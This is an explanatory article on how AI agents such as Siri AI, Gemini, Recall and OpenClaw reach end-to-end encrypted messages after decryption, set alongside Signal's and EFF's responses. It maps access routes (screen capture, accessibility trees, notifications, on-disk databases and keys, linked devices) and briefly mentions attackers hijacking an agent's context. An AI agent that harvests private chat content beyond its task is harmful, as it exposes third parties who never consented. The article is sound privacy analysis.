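# Desktop AI agents and end-to-end encryption's assumption of a trusted endpoint

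## What end-to-end encryption promises and what it assumes about the device

End-to-end encryption (E2EE) lets only the devices of a conversation's participants turn its messages back into readable text. The company that runs the messenger carries the messages across its servers but cannot read them. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage encrypt private conversations this way by default, and billions of people use such services.

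An AI agent is an AI system that reads data and takes actions on a user's behalf across several steps or apps. For example, a user might ask one to find the restaurant Maria suggested and book a table. The agent then has to look through the chat with Maria after the phone has decrypted it. E2EE was never meant to control what happens to a message after decryption. Messenger developers, operating system makers and cryptographers disagree about whether such reading undermines the privacy E2EE offers, on phones as well as desktop computers.

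### One message from keyboard to screen

Suppose Alice writes to Bob: "The biopsy came back clear." Cryptographers call a message in readable form plaintext and its scrambled form ciphertext. (Photos, voice messages and files are plaintext too, until an app encrypts them.) Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, trace the route such a message takes, which goes through the messaging company even though it feels direct:

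1. Alice types the sentence into the app. On her device it is plaintext.
2. Her app encrypts it for Bob, which produces ciphertext.
3. The ciphertext travels to the company's servers and on to Bob's phone. The company, the phone network and anyone listening in on either handle only ciphertext.
4. Bob's app decrypts it with a secret key that his device created and stores. It is plaintext again.
5. The app shows the sentence on Bob's screen and usually keeps a copy, so that he can scroll back to it next month.

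The security of end-to-end encryption depends on who holds the keys. In *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that WhatsApp's keys exist only on users' devices, so even a malicious employee at its parent company, Meta, or a hacker on Meta's servers should never be able to read a message.

*AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) recounts the case of a Nebraska mother who helped her daughter get an abortion in 2022. Meta gave law enforcement their unencrypted Facebook Messenger conversations, which became key evidence in convicting both of them. Whittaker is the president of Signal and has an obvious stake in the argument, but with E2EE, Meta would have had only ciphertext to hand over. Investigators could still have tried to get the messages from the mother's and daughter's phones.

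### What an outsider must not learn

Cryptographers call the core guarantee confidentiality, and they define it more strictly than in everyday usage. Outsiders must learn nothing about a message's content, not even, in two examples from Knodel and colleagues, which letter it begins with or whether it contains a given word.

To put this formally, let *m* be the message, *c* the ciphertext and *f* any question whose answer depends on *m*, such as "does it contain the word biopsy?" For every attacker with realistic computing power:

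$$\Pr[\text{right answer to } f(m) \mid c, \text{length of } m] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{right answer to } f(m) \mid \text{length of } m] + \varepsilon$$

Here ε is an advantage too small to be useful. An attacker who already knows that Alice had a hospital appointment may guess quite well, but seeing the ciphertext does not improve the guess.

Since *f* can be any question, the guarantee also covers facts derived from a message. A summary of Alice and Bob's chat counts as content, and so does the label "medical". A company that received only that label would still learn something that E2EE is supposed to keep from it. This matters for AI because summaries, labels and answers are most of what an AI system produces from a conversation.

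End-to-end encryption does not protect everything in transit. Metadata, meaning who wrote to whom, when, how often and at what length, generally travels unencrypted. Messaging apps also make small exceptions for convenience, such as fetching link previews, and researchers grade apps by how extensive these exceptions are.

*Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, Celi and colleagues, 2023) requires three properties besides confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody can alter a message in transit unnoticed, and authentication means that participants can verify each other's identities. Forward secrecy means that someone who records ciphertext today and breaks into Bob's phone next year still cannot decrypt the recording.

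### Why the guarantee stops at the device

Bob cannot read ciphertext, so the messenger app on his device has to decrypt each message and show it to him. The app relies on the operating system (iOS, Android, Windows or macOS) for nearly every step. The operating system runs the keyboard, draws the letters on the screen, stores the files, displays the notifications, and controls which other programs can access any of this. An endpoint is a participant's device together with the software on it that handles the readable message. Encryption protects the route between endpoints, but once Alice's message has arrived, its safety depends on the rest of Bob's device.

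Security engineers stated this assumption explicitly long before AI agents existed. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) set out a threat model, a statement of which attackers a system should withstand, for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. They assumed that "the end-systems engaging in a protocol exchange have not themselves been compromised", and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network in between. They made the first assumption because they considered it "extraordinarily difficult" to protect a conversation when an attacker controls one end, although good design can limit the damage.

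The phrase "trusted endpoint" is therefore slightly misleading, because in security engineering a trusted component is one that the system depends on, whether or not it deserves trust. According to Knodel and colleagues, E2EE works only if the messaging company writes correct code, the device manufacturer and its suppliers provide a secure device, and users take sensible precautions. Alice didn't choose Bob's device or habits, but she depends on them as much as on her own.

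*The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (2025), which describes the IETF's standard for encrypted group messaging, still makes roughly the same distinction. Even a totally compromised delivery server should not be able to read messages, but an attacker who gets into a participant's device is in a far better position. Apps often retain messages unencrypted, so this attacker "does not have to break encryption at all". The IETF recommends that apps encrypt whatever they store and, where this threat is serious, delete messages as soon as practical. Forward secrecy does not help here, since destroying old keys does not remove the chat history that the participant can still read on the device.

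Doubts about the assumption of a trusted endpoint predate AI agents by several years. In a 2019 draft submitted to the IETF, Arkko argued that a threat model concerned only with communications security was becoming outdated.

### The risks that were always outside

E2EE has never protected messages against any of the following:

- Malware on either device can read messages once the app has decrypted them.
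- Anyone holding an unlocked phone can read what is on it, including a thief, a police officer who has seized it, or an opposing lawyer who obtained it in a civil suit.
- The recipient can take a screenshot, or copy the text and post it somewhere. Disappearing messages leave less for a later intruder to find, but they cannot prevent this.
- A backup can place a readable copy of the whole chat history on a cloud company's servers.

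In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, Green (2025) says that E2EE exists to deliver data securely and does not dictate what happens to the data afterward, so he regards screenshots, readable backups and surrendered devices as having nothing to do with it. He states the technical guarantee with what he calls a "Big Asterisk", which is that plaintext is available only to the participants' devices and whoever the participants or their devices choose to share it with.

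Knodel and colleagues compare end-to-end encryption to a coded letter delivered by hand to a friend. However good the code is, it can't stop the friend from showing the decoded letter to someone else. They note that the comparison is imperfect because the friend has to decide to show the letter, whereas a company can set up a phone to send out copies of messages automatically, without anyone deciding to share a particular message.

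Backups already worked somewhat like this. They are routine and automatic, they serve a purpose the user wants, and they can carry other people's words off the device. Companies can feel obliged to fix a risk even when it falls outside E2EE's formal guarantee, as they did with backups. Google introduced default end-to-end encryption for phone backups, and Green describes Apple as belatedly starting to follow.

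### Where AI agents fit

An OS-level agent, such as Siri AI on Apple devices or Gemini on Android, is built in by the operating system's maker. An installed agent comes from another company and gets access through permissions that the user grants. Either kind may get at messages through the screen, notifications, or connections that app developers provide. An assistant inside a single messenger is a different case. Meta AI in WhatsApp, as Knodel and colleagues described it in early 2025, could read only the messages that mentioned it by name and explicit replies to those.

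AI features were gaining this broader kind of access at about the same time. Apple's could summarize long iMessage conversations, and Samsung's Galaxy AI could carry out tasks across apps that included WhatsApp. Green expected agents to later read and answer people's email and texts for them, which would require almost unrestricted access to private data. These tasks would also need more computing power than most phones have, so he thought much of the processing, and the data with it, would move to remote servers.

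An AI agent isn't quite like any of the older risks. Unlike malware, it usually has permission from the participant who owns the device. It may go through many conversations during an ordinary errand, whereas someone taking a screenshot deliberately captures one. Backups are the closest match, but they only store messages, while an agent interprets them and acts on what it finds. The 2003 threat model classifies endpoints as compromised or uncompromised, and a phone running an agent that its owner switched on doesn't fit easily into either category.

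Software that routinely reads plaintext for a legitimate purpose may be another familiar endpoint risk, or it may change what users are promised. Green separates E2EE's technical guarantee from the promise made to users, and he gives two hypothetical cases in which the guarantee holds but the promise becomes doubtful. In the first, Apple delivers a message securely, and the recipient's iPhone then uploads the plaintext to other servers where Apple can read it. Apple has used E2EE "in the dullest technical sense", but its statement that it can't decrypt the data now looks doubtful. In the second, one member of a WhatsApp group turns on a service that uploads everything the group writes. The other participants saw a notice about encryption when they joined the chat, and Green asks whether it still describes how WhatsApp treats their data.

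The stricter definition of E2EE that Knodel and colleagues proposed in 2023 requires an application to work only for the end user and not for any other entity, even one that claims to have the user's consent. That would seem to rule out a messenger that passes conversations to its own maker. The implications are much less clear for an agent that sits outside the messenger and works, at least nominally, for the end user. They also write that people who use E2EE expect third-party access to be impossible, whatever the method. By that standard, an agent that sends messages to a company's server is a problem even if the encryption works perfectly.

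### Judging a flow of information by its setting

Cryptography can specify who is able to read a message, but not who ought to read it. Contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, provides a way to describe who ought to. It holds that people keep their privacy when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes those norms with five parameters: sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves.

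The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, has an everyday example. Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The parameters show where the two cases differ:

| Parameter | Shared with another doctor | Sold to a marketing company |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The doctor | The doctor |
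| Recipient | Another doctor | A marketing company |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Health records | Health records |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For payment |

The records are no more secret in one column than in the other. What changes is the recipient and the condition.

Alice's message fits the same scheme. She is both the sender and the subject, the information is medical, Bob is the recipient, and the condition is the confidentiality friends expect of each other. If Bob's agent sends the message to a server to summarize his morning, the message has a new recipient, and the condition becomes whatever terms Bob accepted when he set up the agent. Under the theory, that change matters even though E2EE did everything it was supposed to do. Tech Policy Press similarly says in *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* that pasting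 messages into a chatbot does not strictly violate E2EE but may violate the norms of the conversation.

Bob's consent does not automatically fix this. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes "with consent" as only the most familiar transmission principle; others include "with notice" and "reciprocally". A norm between friends might require any of these, possibly of Alice as well as Bob. The paper also concedes that norms do not exist for every possible flow, so whether a flow is appropriate sometimes has no answer. That may well be the case for now with agents reading private chats, since people have had little time to form expectations about them.

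Researchers disagree about how well the theory handles agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may work in many settings at once, turn one instruction into actions across several services, and help shape the norms by which people would judge it. Some researchers think the underlying idea is sound and only its application needs to change, while others would supplement or replace the theory.

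## How agents reach decrypted messages

An AI agent has to get a message's text on a participant's device, after the messenger has decrypted it. It might look at the screen, or read the description of the screen that the operating system provides for blind users. It might also read notifications, query a search index, open the files where the app stores its history, or join the account as an additional device.

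An agent's model works from its context, the text and images that the agent supplies for each request. A message can enter the context without leaving the phone if the model runs there, but it has to be sent to a company's server if the model runs on one. The agent or the operating system may also save a copy of the message in a local database or in the user's account history.

An OS-level agent starts with much of the access it needs, while an installed agent usually has to request it through a series of prompts during setup.

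### Screen capture

Suppose Bob has a chat open and asks an assistant about it. Screen capture then works roughly like this:

1. The messenger passes the decrypted text to the operating system, which draws it.
2. The operating system combines the open windows into a single image for the display.
3. A capture function copies that image, or part of it.
4. Text-recognition software extracts the words, or a model that accepts images reads them directly.
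5. The result enters the model's context or goes into a store for later.

macOS requires the user's permission before an installed agent can record the screen, and Android asks before an app starts capturing. An ordinary Windows program can capture the screen without asking. For an OS-level agent, only the settings that its maker chose to provide apply.

Messaging apps can sometimes detect an AI assistant trying to read their screens. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, announced that Signal would block capture on the Android versions where it can detect this, which implies that on some versions it can't. On iOS 27, Signal instead blocks all screenshots by default, so it doesn't have to detect what is attempting them.

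### Recall, Siri AI and Gemini

Microsoft Recall, a feature of newer Windows 11 computers, captures the screen before the user asks it anything. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), Signal describes it as taking screenshots every few seconds and storing them in a searchable database. Bob could later search for the restaurant Maria mentioned and find a screenshot of her message. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, withdrew it after an outcry over security, and a year later brought back a redesigned version that users have to switch on.

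Recall's snapshots stay on the PC. According to jlund, apps have almost no control over what Recall captures, except through a flag meant for copy-protected films, which Signal Desktop now sets. Recall skips private browsing windows by default, but not private messengers. Because the snapshots are pictures of the screen, deleting a message in the messenger would not delete the picture.

Siri AI, which Apple released with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, reads the screen when the user invokes the assistant, a feature Apple calls onscreen awareness. In an example from Apple (2026), a user receives a text about a potluck with friends, asks Siri what to bring, and then adds a recipe to the Notes app. Presumably one of the friends wrote the text, so Siri starts by reading another person's message.

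Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes Siri's system orchestrator as a layer that manages the data flowing among the screen, the phone's search index and the tools that carry out actions inside apps. The model that produces the answer may run on the phone or on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests. Apple says these servers don't store personal data or let anyone see it.

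The screen doesn't show whether Bob's device or Apple's servers handled a request, as the anoni.net community points out in *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026). Bob can check afterward in the Apple Intelligence Report, which Apple says lists the requests his device sent to Private Cloud Compute. But he can't keep requests off the servers and still use all of Siri AI. An Apple product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that the company offers no way to allow only the on-device features.

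Siri AI also keeps a history of its own conversations. The Siri app syncs that history across a user's devices through iCloud, according to Apple's launch text, reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026). If Siri quotes Alice's message in an answer, the quotation presumably enters that history, even if the original was a disappearing message.

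As of early November 2026, Siri AI ran on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone 16 and later models, and many recent iPads and Macs. It launched in English, and Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in late October. Apple does not offer it in mainland China. In the European Union, it is available on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. The security researcher Will Dormann (2026) reported that upgrading to iOS 27 turned Apple Intelligence features back on for users who had switched them off.

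On Android, Gemini can read the screen when the user opens it over another app. Google's *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* explains that Gemini uploads the information on the screen when the user taps a suggestion. Users once had to tap "Ask about screen" to ask their own question about it. Android Authority's *Gemini stops making you manually hit 'Ask about screen'* (December 2025) reported that Gemini had begun to read the screen without that tap when a question seemed to need it. Google calls this feature Intelligent Screen Context and offers it only in English.

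The feature has separate switches for "Use text from screen" and "Use screenshot". The first suggests that Gemini can receive the words directly, without recognizing them in a screenshot. By November 2026, *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* described a "Use screen and app data" control, which applied to every app at once.

Google is clearer than Apple about where the data goes. Its Gemini privacy notice of October 26 (Google, 2026) lists screen content among the information it collects. A user who asks Gemini about an open chat can therefore expect Google's servers to receive what is visible.

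Gemini also has a beta feature, screen automation, that operates other apps by itself. It opens an app in a virtual phone environment on the device, reads the screen and taps buttons. The user can watch or take over. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* states that the permission lets Gemini "read and interact with other apps' screen content". So far the feature works only in selected apps, on a few recent Pixel and Samsung phones in the US and Korea. Google's examples are rides, food and groceries. Screen automation is less relevant to private chats today than Intelligent Screen Context, but it is closer to what people usually mean by an agent.

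### The accessibility interface

Screen readers let blind people use phones and computers by reading an app's contents aloud. They can't do this reliably from a picture, so the operating system's accessibility interface gives them a structured description of the app's user interface and a way to press buttons for the user. An AI agent needs the same description and the same ability to press buttons.

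The description is a tree. A window contains a list, the list contains messages, and each message has text, a role (such as "heading" or "button") and a state (such as "checked" or "disabled"). Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *MINIM* that agents often prefer this tree to screenshots because it is more stable. The agent also doesn't need text recognition to read the tree, so it gets Alice's exact words.

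An agent reads the tree repeatedly, because every action changes the screen. Yu and colleagues describe the loop formally. Let *T* be the user's task, *X<sub>t</sub>* the full tree at step *t*, and *Z<sub>t</sub>* the part of it that reaches the server where the model runs. The agent then chooses its next action *a<sub>t</sub>* according to its policy π:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid Z_t, T)$$

Yu and colleagues write that, in standard deployments, the server receives the whole tree whether or not the task requires it. An agent asked to summarize one email may also send data from sidebar notifications, background windows and unrelated browser tabs. Over a twenty-step task, it could send twenty such trees. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on web pages, including Gmail, so they did not measure how much private chat text real agents collect this way. But a desktop messenger usually shows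 the latest line of each recent conversation beside the open one, and an agent that sends the full tree would send those lines too.

The user has to grant accessibility access on macOS and Android, whereas Windows lets ordinary programs read most other windows without asking. Apple does not let third-party iPhone apps read one another's screens this way. An Android messenger can check which accessibility services are running, but this check does not show whether a service has read a particular message.

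Whittaker uses Meta's Muse, an installed agent, as an example of agents that get "deep permissions that users are encouraged to grant them during setup". She writes that many such agents rely on accessibility settings that operating system makers intended for people who need help using their apps. Cluley describes Muse's access in the same terms in *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*, but he is summarizing Signal's post, so the two accounts are not independent. Neither writer explains how much of a chat Muse reads in practice, or what Meta keeps.

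### Notifications

When Alice's message reaches Bob's locked phone, the messenger decrypts it in the background and gives the operating system a notification to display, typically with her name and the beginning of the text. Other software with access to notifications can then read that text, even if Bob never opens the chat.

On Android, an installed agent needs a permission called notification access to read notifications, and this one permission covers most apps. The messenger can leave the message text out of a notification, but Android doesn't report to it which programs read the notification. This route exposes less history than the others. It covers new messages, often shortened, and usually nothing from chats that Bob has muted.

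Gemini can also reach messages through notifications. Before the release of Siri AI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Gemini had no access to notifications by default. Users could grant it through a connection called Utilities, which let Gemini read, summarize and answer notifications from apps including WhatsApp and Signal. By November 2026 the relevant connection was called Device Assistance. Gemini also needs it for basic functions such as setting a timer, so EFF thinks most Gemini users already have it on, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*.

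Apple can summarize notifications from any app and says that on-device models produce the summaries. If so, an AI system reads Alice's message to summarize it but does not send it anywhere. EFF could not establish the same for Gemini. It found nothing in the Utilities documentation about what Google collects or stores from notifications, and when it asked, Google replied with a general statement about its data protections.

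### Search indexes and app interfaces

Users often want to ask about a message without first finding it. To allow this, Siri AI uses Spotlight, the search system on Apple devices, which keeps an index of the user's content. The index is "semantic", meaning that it can match a question to a passage with a similar meaning even if the words differ. For example, "When are we eating?" might find a message that says "food at 7:30".

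In Apple's launch example, which MacDailyNews reproduces, a user asks what a family member suggested doing during a visit. Siri searches the user's messages and finds that the relative wanted to bake a family recipe together. It then retrieves the recipe from an old email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. Siri therefore acts in two other apps based on the relative's words, though the relative only sent a text and an email.

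Klosowski (2026) notes in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that once a user enables Siri AI, pulling down on the screen to search for an app or a contact also calls up Siri.

This search includes Apple's Messages app. According to Apple, it includes another company's messenger only if the developers integrate the app with Spotlight. Those developers therefore know what their app contributed, but not which questions an assistant later answers with it. Apple states that the index works entirely on the device, but that statement does not necessarily cover the passages a search returns. If a server has to produce the answer, Siri would presumably need to send the relevant passages to that server.

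Developers build app interfaces to let an assistant perform specific functions in their apps. For example, Siri can send a WhatsApp message this way. The text may then reach a company that would otherwise never have seen it. EFF reported that when a user dictated a WhatsApp message to the older Siri, the text and the recipient's phone number went to Apple's servers. Apple called this expected behavior for apps that use its Siri extension.

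Gemini had a similar connection to WhatsApp. Google could see messages that users composed through Gemini and by default kept them in the user's Gemini activity history, where human reviewers might read them. Google still stored the messages for 72 hours if users turned the history off.

These interfaces are spreading. According to a post on Apple's developer forum, the iOS 27.3 beta lets every outside developer offer functions to Siri AI, where previously only certain kinds of app could. A messenger's developers have more control over this route than over any other, because it exists only if they build it. Signal has not built such an interface for Gemini, so Gemini can't request Signal messages from the app, although it may still read them from the screen or from notifications.

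### Message files on disk

Messengers usually keep their chat history in a database file. A program that can open and decode this file gets the complete history of every chat without needing the screen. This includes messages Bob has forgotten and attachments he never opened.

On phones, iOS and Android largely prevent apps from reading each other's files by giving each app its own storage area, although the operating system itself controls those areas. On computers, a program running under Bob's account can usually read most of Bob's files, though macOS protects some folders, including the one with the Messages history, until Bob grants a permission called Full Disk Access.

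Signal Desktop encrypts its database, so someone who copies only the file can't read it. But the app has to be able to unlock the database whenever Bob opens it, so the key must be available on the same computer. A program already running under Bob's account may be able to obtain the key, depending on how well the operating system protects it.

A messenger generally can't tell that another program has read its files. Whittaker concedes that blocking screenshots doesn't prevent this. She writes that agents "could potentially" retrieve content already on the device this way, but she does not report having seen Siri AI or Gemini read Signal's files.

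Several installed agents routinely work with files. Anthropic's Claude Cowork works in folders that the user shares with it. OpenAI's Codex, originally a coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer within limits that the user can widen. Both rely on models that run on their companies' servers, so any text the model reads must be sent there. Neither needs access to a messenger for its usual work, but if Bob shares a folder that contains an exported chat, the agent can read the chat like any other document.

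### Linked devices and connectors

WhatsApp and Signal let people use one account on several devices. When Bob scans a code with his phone to link his computer, the computer becomes a linked device with its own keys. From then on, Alice's app encrypts her messages to him for the computer as well as for his phone.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and usually control by chat, connects to WhatsApp as a linked device. If a user gives it a separate phone number, it receives only what people send to that number. If the user links it to their own account, its software receives new messages from all their chats, and possibly some older history. The user can restrict which messages the agent responds to, but the software decrypts them all first. OpenClaw works with various models, so the decrypted text might go to an AI company or stay on the user's computer.

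When an agent's software is linked to Bob's account as a new device, it becomes an endpoint itself, whereas the other routes get the text from an existing endpoint. The messenger has to register the new device and shows it in Bob's list of linked devices, but it can't readily detect whether a person or an AI model is reading the messages on it.

Connectors package this kind of access for other agents. A connector is a small program that offers an agent defined functions, such as "search messages" or "send message", often through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A connector for a messenger typically gets its data from a linked device or the files on disk, so it has the same permissions as the route it uses, though a well-designed connector can return only the few messages that match a search.

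### What the documentation leaves out

Google and Apple have published a fair amount about these features, but mostly to explain the settings to users. Less information is available to developers who need to know which software reads their app, and when. Whittaker reports "a significant lack of documentation about how these AI agents actually work". Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS to find out what happens when these systems access an app's data. Signal wants technical specifications covering screen reading, files, notifications and other system interfaces.

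EFF had reached a similar conclusion about earlier versions. Besides the missing information on Gemini's Utilities, it found that Apple seemed to explain how it handles notifications only in a press release. Google has since said in *Android's Agentic Future* that Android's Privacy Dashboard will soon show which AI assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. Bob could then see that Gemini had used his messenger, but apparently not which messages it had read.

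The gaps make some of Signal's statements hard to check. Whittaker writes that the agents capture and store sensitive data and make it accessible to whatever local database or remote server they use. Google confirms on its help page that Gemini uploads screen content. Apple says Siri AI processes data on the device or on servers that retain nothing, and the only lasting record it mentions is the history of conversations with Siri. Signal may know more from its forensic work, but its announcement does not include the findings.

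### One question in a six-person chat

Suppose Bob is in an encrypted group chat with Alice, Chen, Dana, Elif and Farid. On Thursday they exchange six messages. Chen suggests dinner on Saturday. Dana accepts and mentions quitting a job. Alice writes that the biopsy came back clear. Elif will come but can't drink because of a new medication. Bob offers to bring bread. Farid writes that he has just separated from his partner and will come alone.

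Four more messages follow on Friday morning. Chen writes that food will be on the table at 7:30 on Saturday, Dana agrees, Alice asks for a ride, and Elif offers one. At noon Bob asks an assistant, "When does Saturday's dinner start?"

The assistant needs only one message from Chen to answer the question. How much else it can read depends on the route it uses to reach the messages. This example assumes that Bob's phone shows the five latest messages, that he cleared Thursday's notifications but not Friday's, and that the messenger allows each kind of access.

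| Route | Messages from this chat within reach | Other participants whose words are exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Screen capture | 5 | 5 |
| Accessibility interface | 5 | 5 |
| Notifications | 4 | 4 |
| Search index | 2 returned, from 10 stored | 1 in the results, 5 in the index |
| Files on disk | 10, plus older history | 5 |
| Device linked before Thursday | 10 | 5 |

Screen capture shows the assistant only what Bob sees, but those five messages come from all five other people, and one is about Farid's separation. Gemini would send the messages to Google's servers. Siri AI might keep them on the phone or send them to Private Cloud Compute, and Bob wouldn't know which at the time.

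The search index, by contrast, holds all ten messages, including the one about Alice's biopsy, but a good search returns only Chen's two messages about Saturday, so the model reads one other person's words and nothing sensitive. An agent with access to the files or a linked device could be equally selective if it searched locally and gave the model only the matches. It could also put the whole chat into the model's context, which is simpler and sometimes produces a better answer. The last two rows therefore show what an agent could read, which may be far more than it actually reads.

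The first two rows would be larger on a computer. If Bob's messenger also shows the latest line of eight other conversations, a capture of the full window adds up to eight messages, some from people who don't know about the dinner. If Bob had read the chat on a Windows PC with Recall running and nothing blocking it, Recall could have saved pictures of all ten messages in its database before he asked anything.

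## The messenger developers' case: agents take away a guarantee the app used to give

Signal's developers argue that they could once promise privacy because of how they designed the app, and that agents inside the operating system take this ability away. Their objection doesn't depend on anyone misusing a message.

### The argument in Signal's terms

Signal has made its case in blog posts, interviews and a conference talk. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

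1. A messenger controls only its own code. It can promise privacy only if the operating system stays neutral, meaning that the system displays and stores messages for the app without using their contents for anything else.
2. An OS-level agent reads what apps display in order to answer questions and carry out tasks. An operating system with such an agent is no longer neutral.
3. Once an agent has captured a message, the messenger can't encrypt that copy, delete it or find out where it went.
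4. Whether the message stays private therefore depends on Apple, Google or Microsoft. The messenger can't guarantee it independently, however sound the encryption is.

The conclusion depends on the word "independently", which comes from Whittaker's post of November 20, 2026. She writes that Signal's guarantee has rested for over a decade on open-source code and a formally verified encryption protocol, meaning that researchers have mathematically proved some of its properties. Outside experts can examine both. With the new agents, even Signal's developers have had to work out from the outside what happens to the data.

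The argument therefore applies even if no message ever leaks. Suppose Siri AI sends Alice's message to a server, answers Bob's question and retains nothing, as Apple describes. Apple could then promise that the message stayed private, but Signal could only repeat Apple's promise. Whittaker has the same objection to confidential computing, in which a server processes data inside protected hardware meant to hide it from the server's operator. She argues that even if the hardware works, the provider still decides how much privacy to guarantee.

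### From Recall to Siri AI

The argument began with Microsoft Recall. In May 2025, jlund complained that Microsoft had given developers no proper way to keep Recall out of their apps, and warned that AI agents could "break the blood-brain barrier" between apps and operating systems. The blood-brain barrier is a layer of cells that lets the blood supply the brain while keeping most harmful substances out. Similarly, an app needs a screen, storage and a network connection from the operating system, but the system isn't supposed to have free use of the app's contents. The comparison somewhat overstates the old separation, because operating systems always had the technical ability to read an app's contents, and the barrier was largely their makers' decision not to use it.

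Signal also wanted outsiders to be able to check its promises on every platform, and jlund wrote that Signal would stop supporting a platform that made this impossible.

By that November, Whittaker was applying the argument to agents in general. She said that an agent's access to Signal contacts and messages "nullifies our reason for being" (Nolan, 2025, *Signal's president warns AI agents are an existential threat*). She thought the danger extended to anyone who builds apps for phones or computers.

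Whittaker and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari set out the premise about neutrality most fully in December 2025, at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. According to the abstract of their talk, CCC's *AI Agent, AI Spy* (2025), operating systems used to be fairly neutral managers of a computer's resources, but agents turn them into systems that pursue goals and that the companies that develop them, rather than users or app developers, ultimately control. Whittaker and Tiwari also applied this argument to web browsers such as OpenAI's Atlas, since people reach so many other services through browsers.

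At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Whittaker said that Signal's encryption "no longer matters" if an attacker can hijack the context of an agent with nearly unlimited permissions (*AI agents 'perilous' for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*, The Star, 2026). CyberInsider reported a more limited claim that the encryption remains mathematically sound but apps can no longer guarantee privacy on their own.

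Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that Copilot would do people's Christmas shopping by following their family group chats. In June, Whittaker responded that this would require access to her credit card, browser, calendar and Signal messages, among other things, and called it "a kind of a backdoor", according to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. A backdoor usually means a way around a system's protection that its users don't know about or didn't agree to. The term fits Alice's position better than Bob's, since Bob may have set up the agent himself.

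Some of this language goes further than the argument supports. The abstract of the December talk describes end-to-end encryption as "effectively useless" once the operating system can take screenshots of messages. But even with an agent on Bob's phone, encryption still stops a phone company, a hacker on Signal's servers or an investigator who demands records from Signal from reading the messages. The claim in Whittaker's November post that Signal can no longer guarantee privacy independently is easier to defend.

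That post calls the agents an "existential threat" to Signal, but it is more hopeful than her earlier remarks. Whittaker is "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple are talking to Signal about how agents should treat privacy-sensitive apps. Neither company has publicly confirmed the talks in response to the post. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, reported that Google and Microsoft declined to comment and Apple did not immediately respond.

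### What Signal wants changed

Whittaker and Tiwari called their December proposal a "tourniquet", an emergency measure to stop the damage while others work on a lasting solution. It had four points:

- Operating systems should offer developers an official way to mark an app as sensitive, which would keep agents out of it by default.
- Users should be able to grant or deny AI access app by app.
- Operating system makers and app developers should disclose in plain language what data their AI systems access, how they use it and how they protect it.
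- Researchers who look for weaknesses in these systems should have encouragement and legal protection. Whittaker and Tiwari credit technically informed outrage with making Microsoft redesign Recall.

In November 2026, Whittaker said developers should have an easy, well-documented way to opt an app out of AI access, covering screen reading, files, notifications and other system interfaces. She also asked operating system makers to publish better technical specifications of how their agents access and process data.

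The opt-out has to work without damaging the app's core functions. Signal can already block some capture by blocking screenshots, but people who want an ordinary screenshot then have to turn the protection off. jlund also saw a problem for blind users, because some screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly while it is on. A dedicated opt-out could distinguish an AI agent from a screen reader, though the operating system would have to enforce the distinction when both use the accessibility interface.

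The two remedies of 2026 leave out app-by-app control for users, perhaps because Apple had introduced a version of it a few weeks earlier. But the change also makes it clearer that Signal wants the developer to have the power to refuse.

### EFF's campaign and a stricter proposal

EFF approaches the same problem from the user's side. Its Encrypt It Already campaign, which began in January 2026, made nine demands of six companies: Apple, Bluesky, Google, Meta, Ring and Telegram. EFF divided the demands into promises to keep, defaults to change and new protections to offer.

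| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Promises to keep | Encrypted group messages on Facebook; encrypted RCS (the successor to SMS) between Apple and Android phones; encrypted direct messages on Bluesky |
| Defaults to change | Encryption by default for Telegram direct messages, WhatsApp backups and Ring cameras |
| New protections | Encrypted backups for Google Authenticator; encrypted Android backups; app-by-app AI permissions from Apple and Google |

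Eight of the nine requests in EFF's Encrypt It Already campaign are about encrypting something end to end. The ninth would let users keep AI out of secure chat apps, so EFF evidently considers this part of the same protection. EFF explains this request by saying that Google and Apple keep adding AI features without clear ways to control which apps those features can access, as quoted in AppleInsider's *Encrypt It Already campaign challenges big tech to keep your data secure*. EFF also holds that system-level AI should reach encrypted conversations only if the user has opted in.

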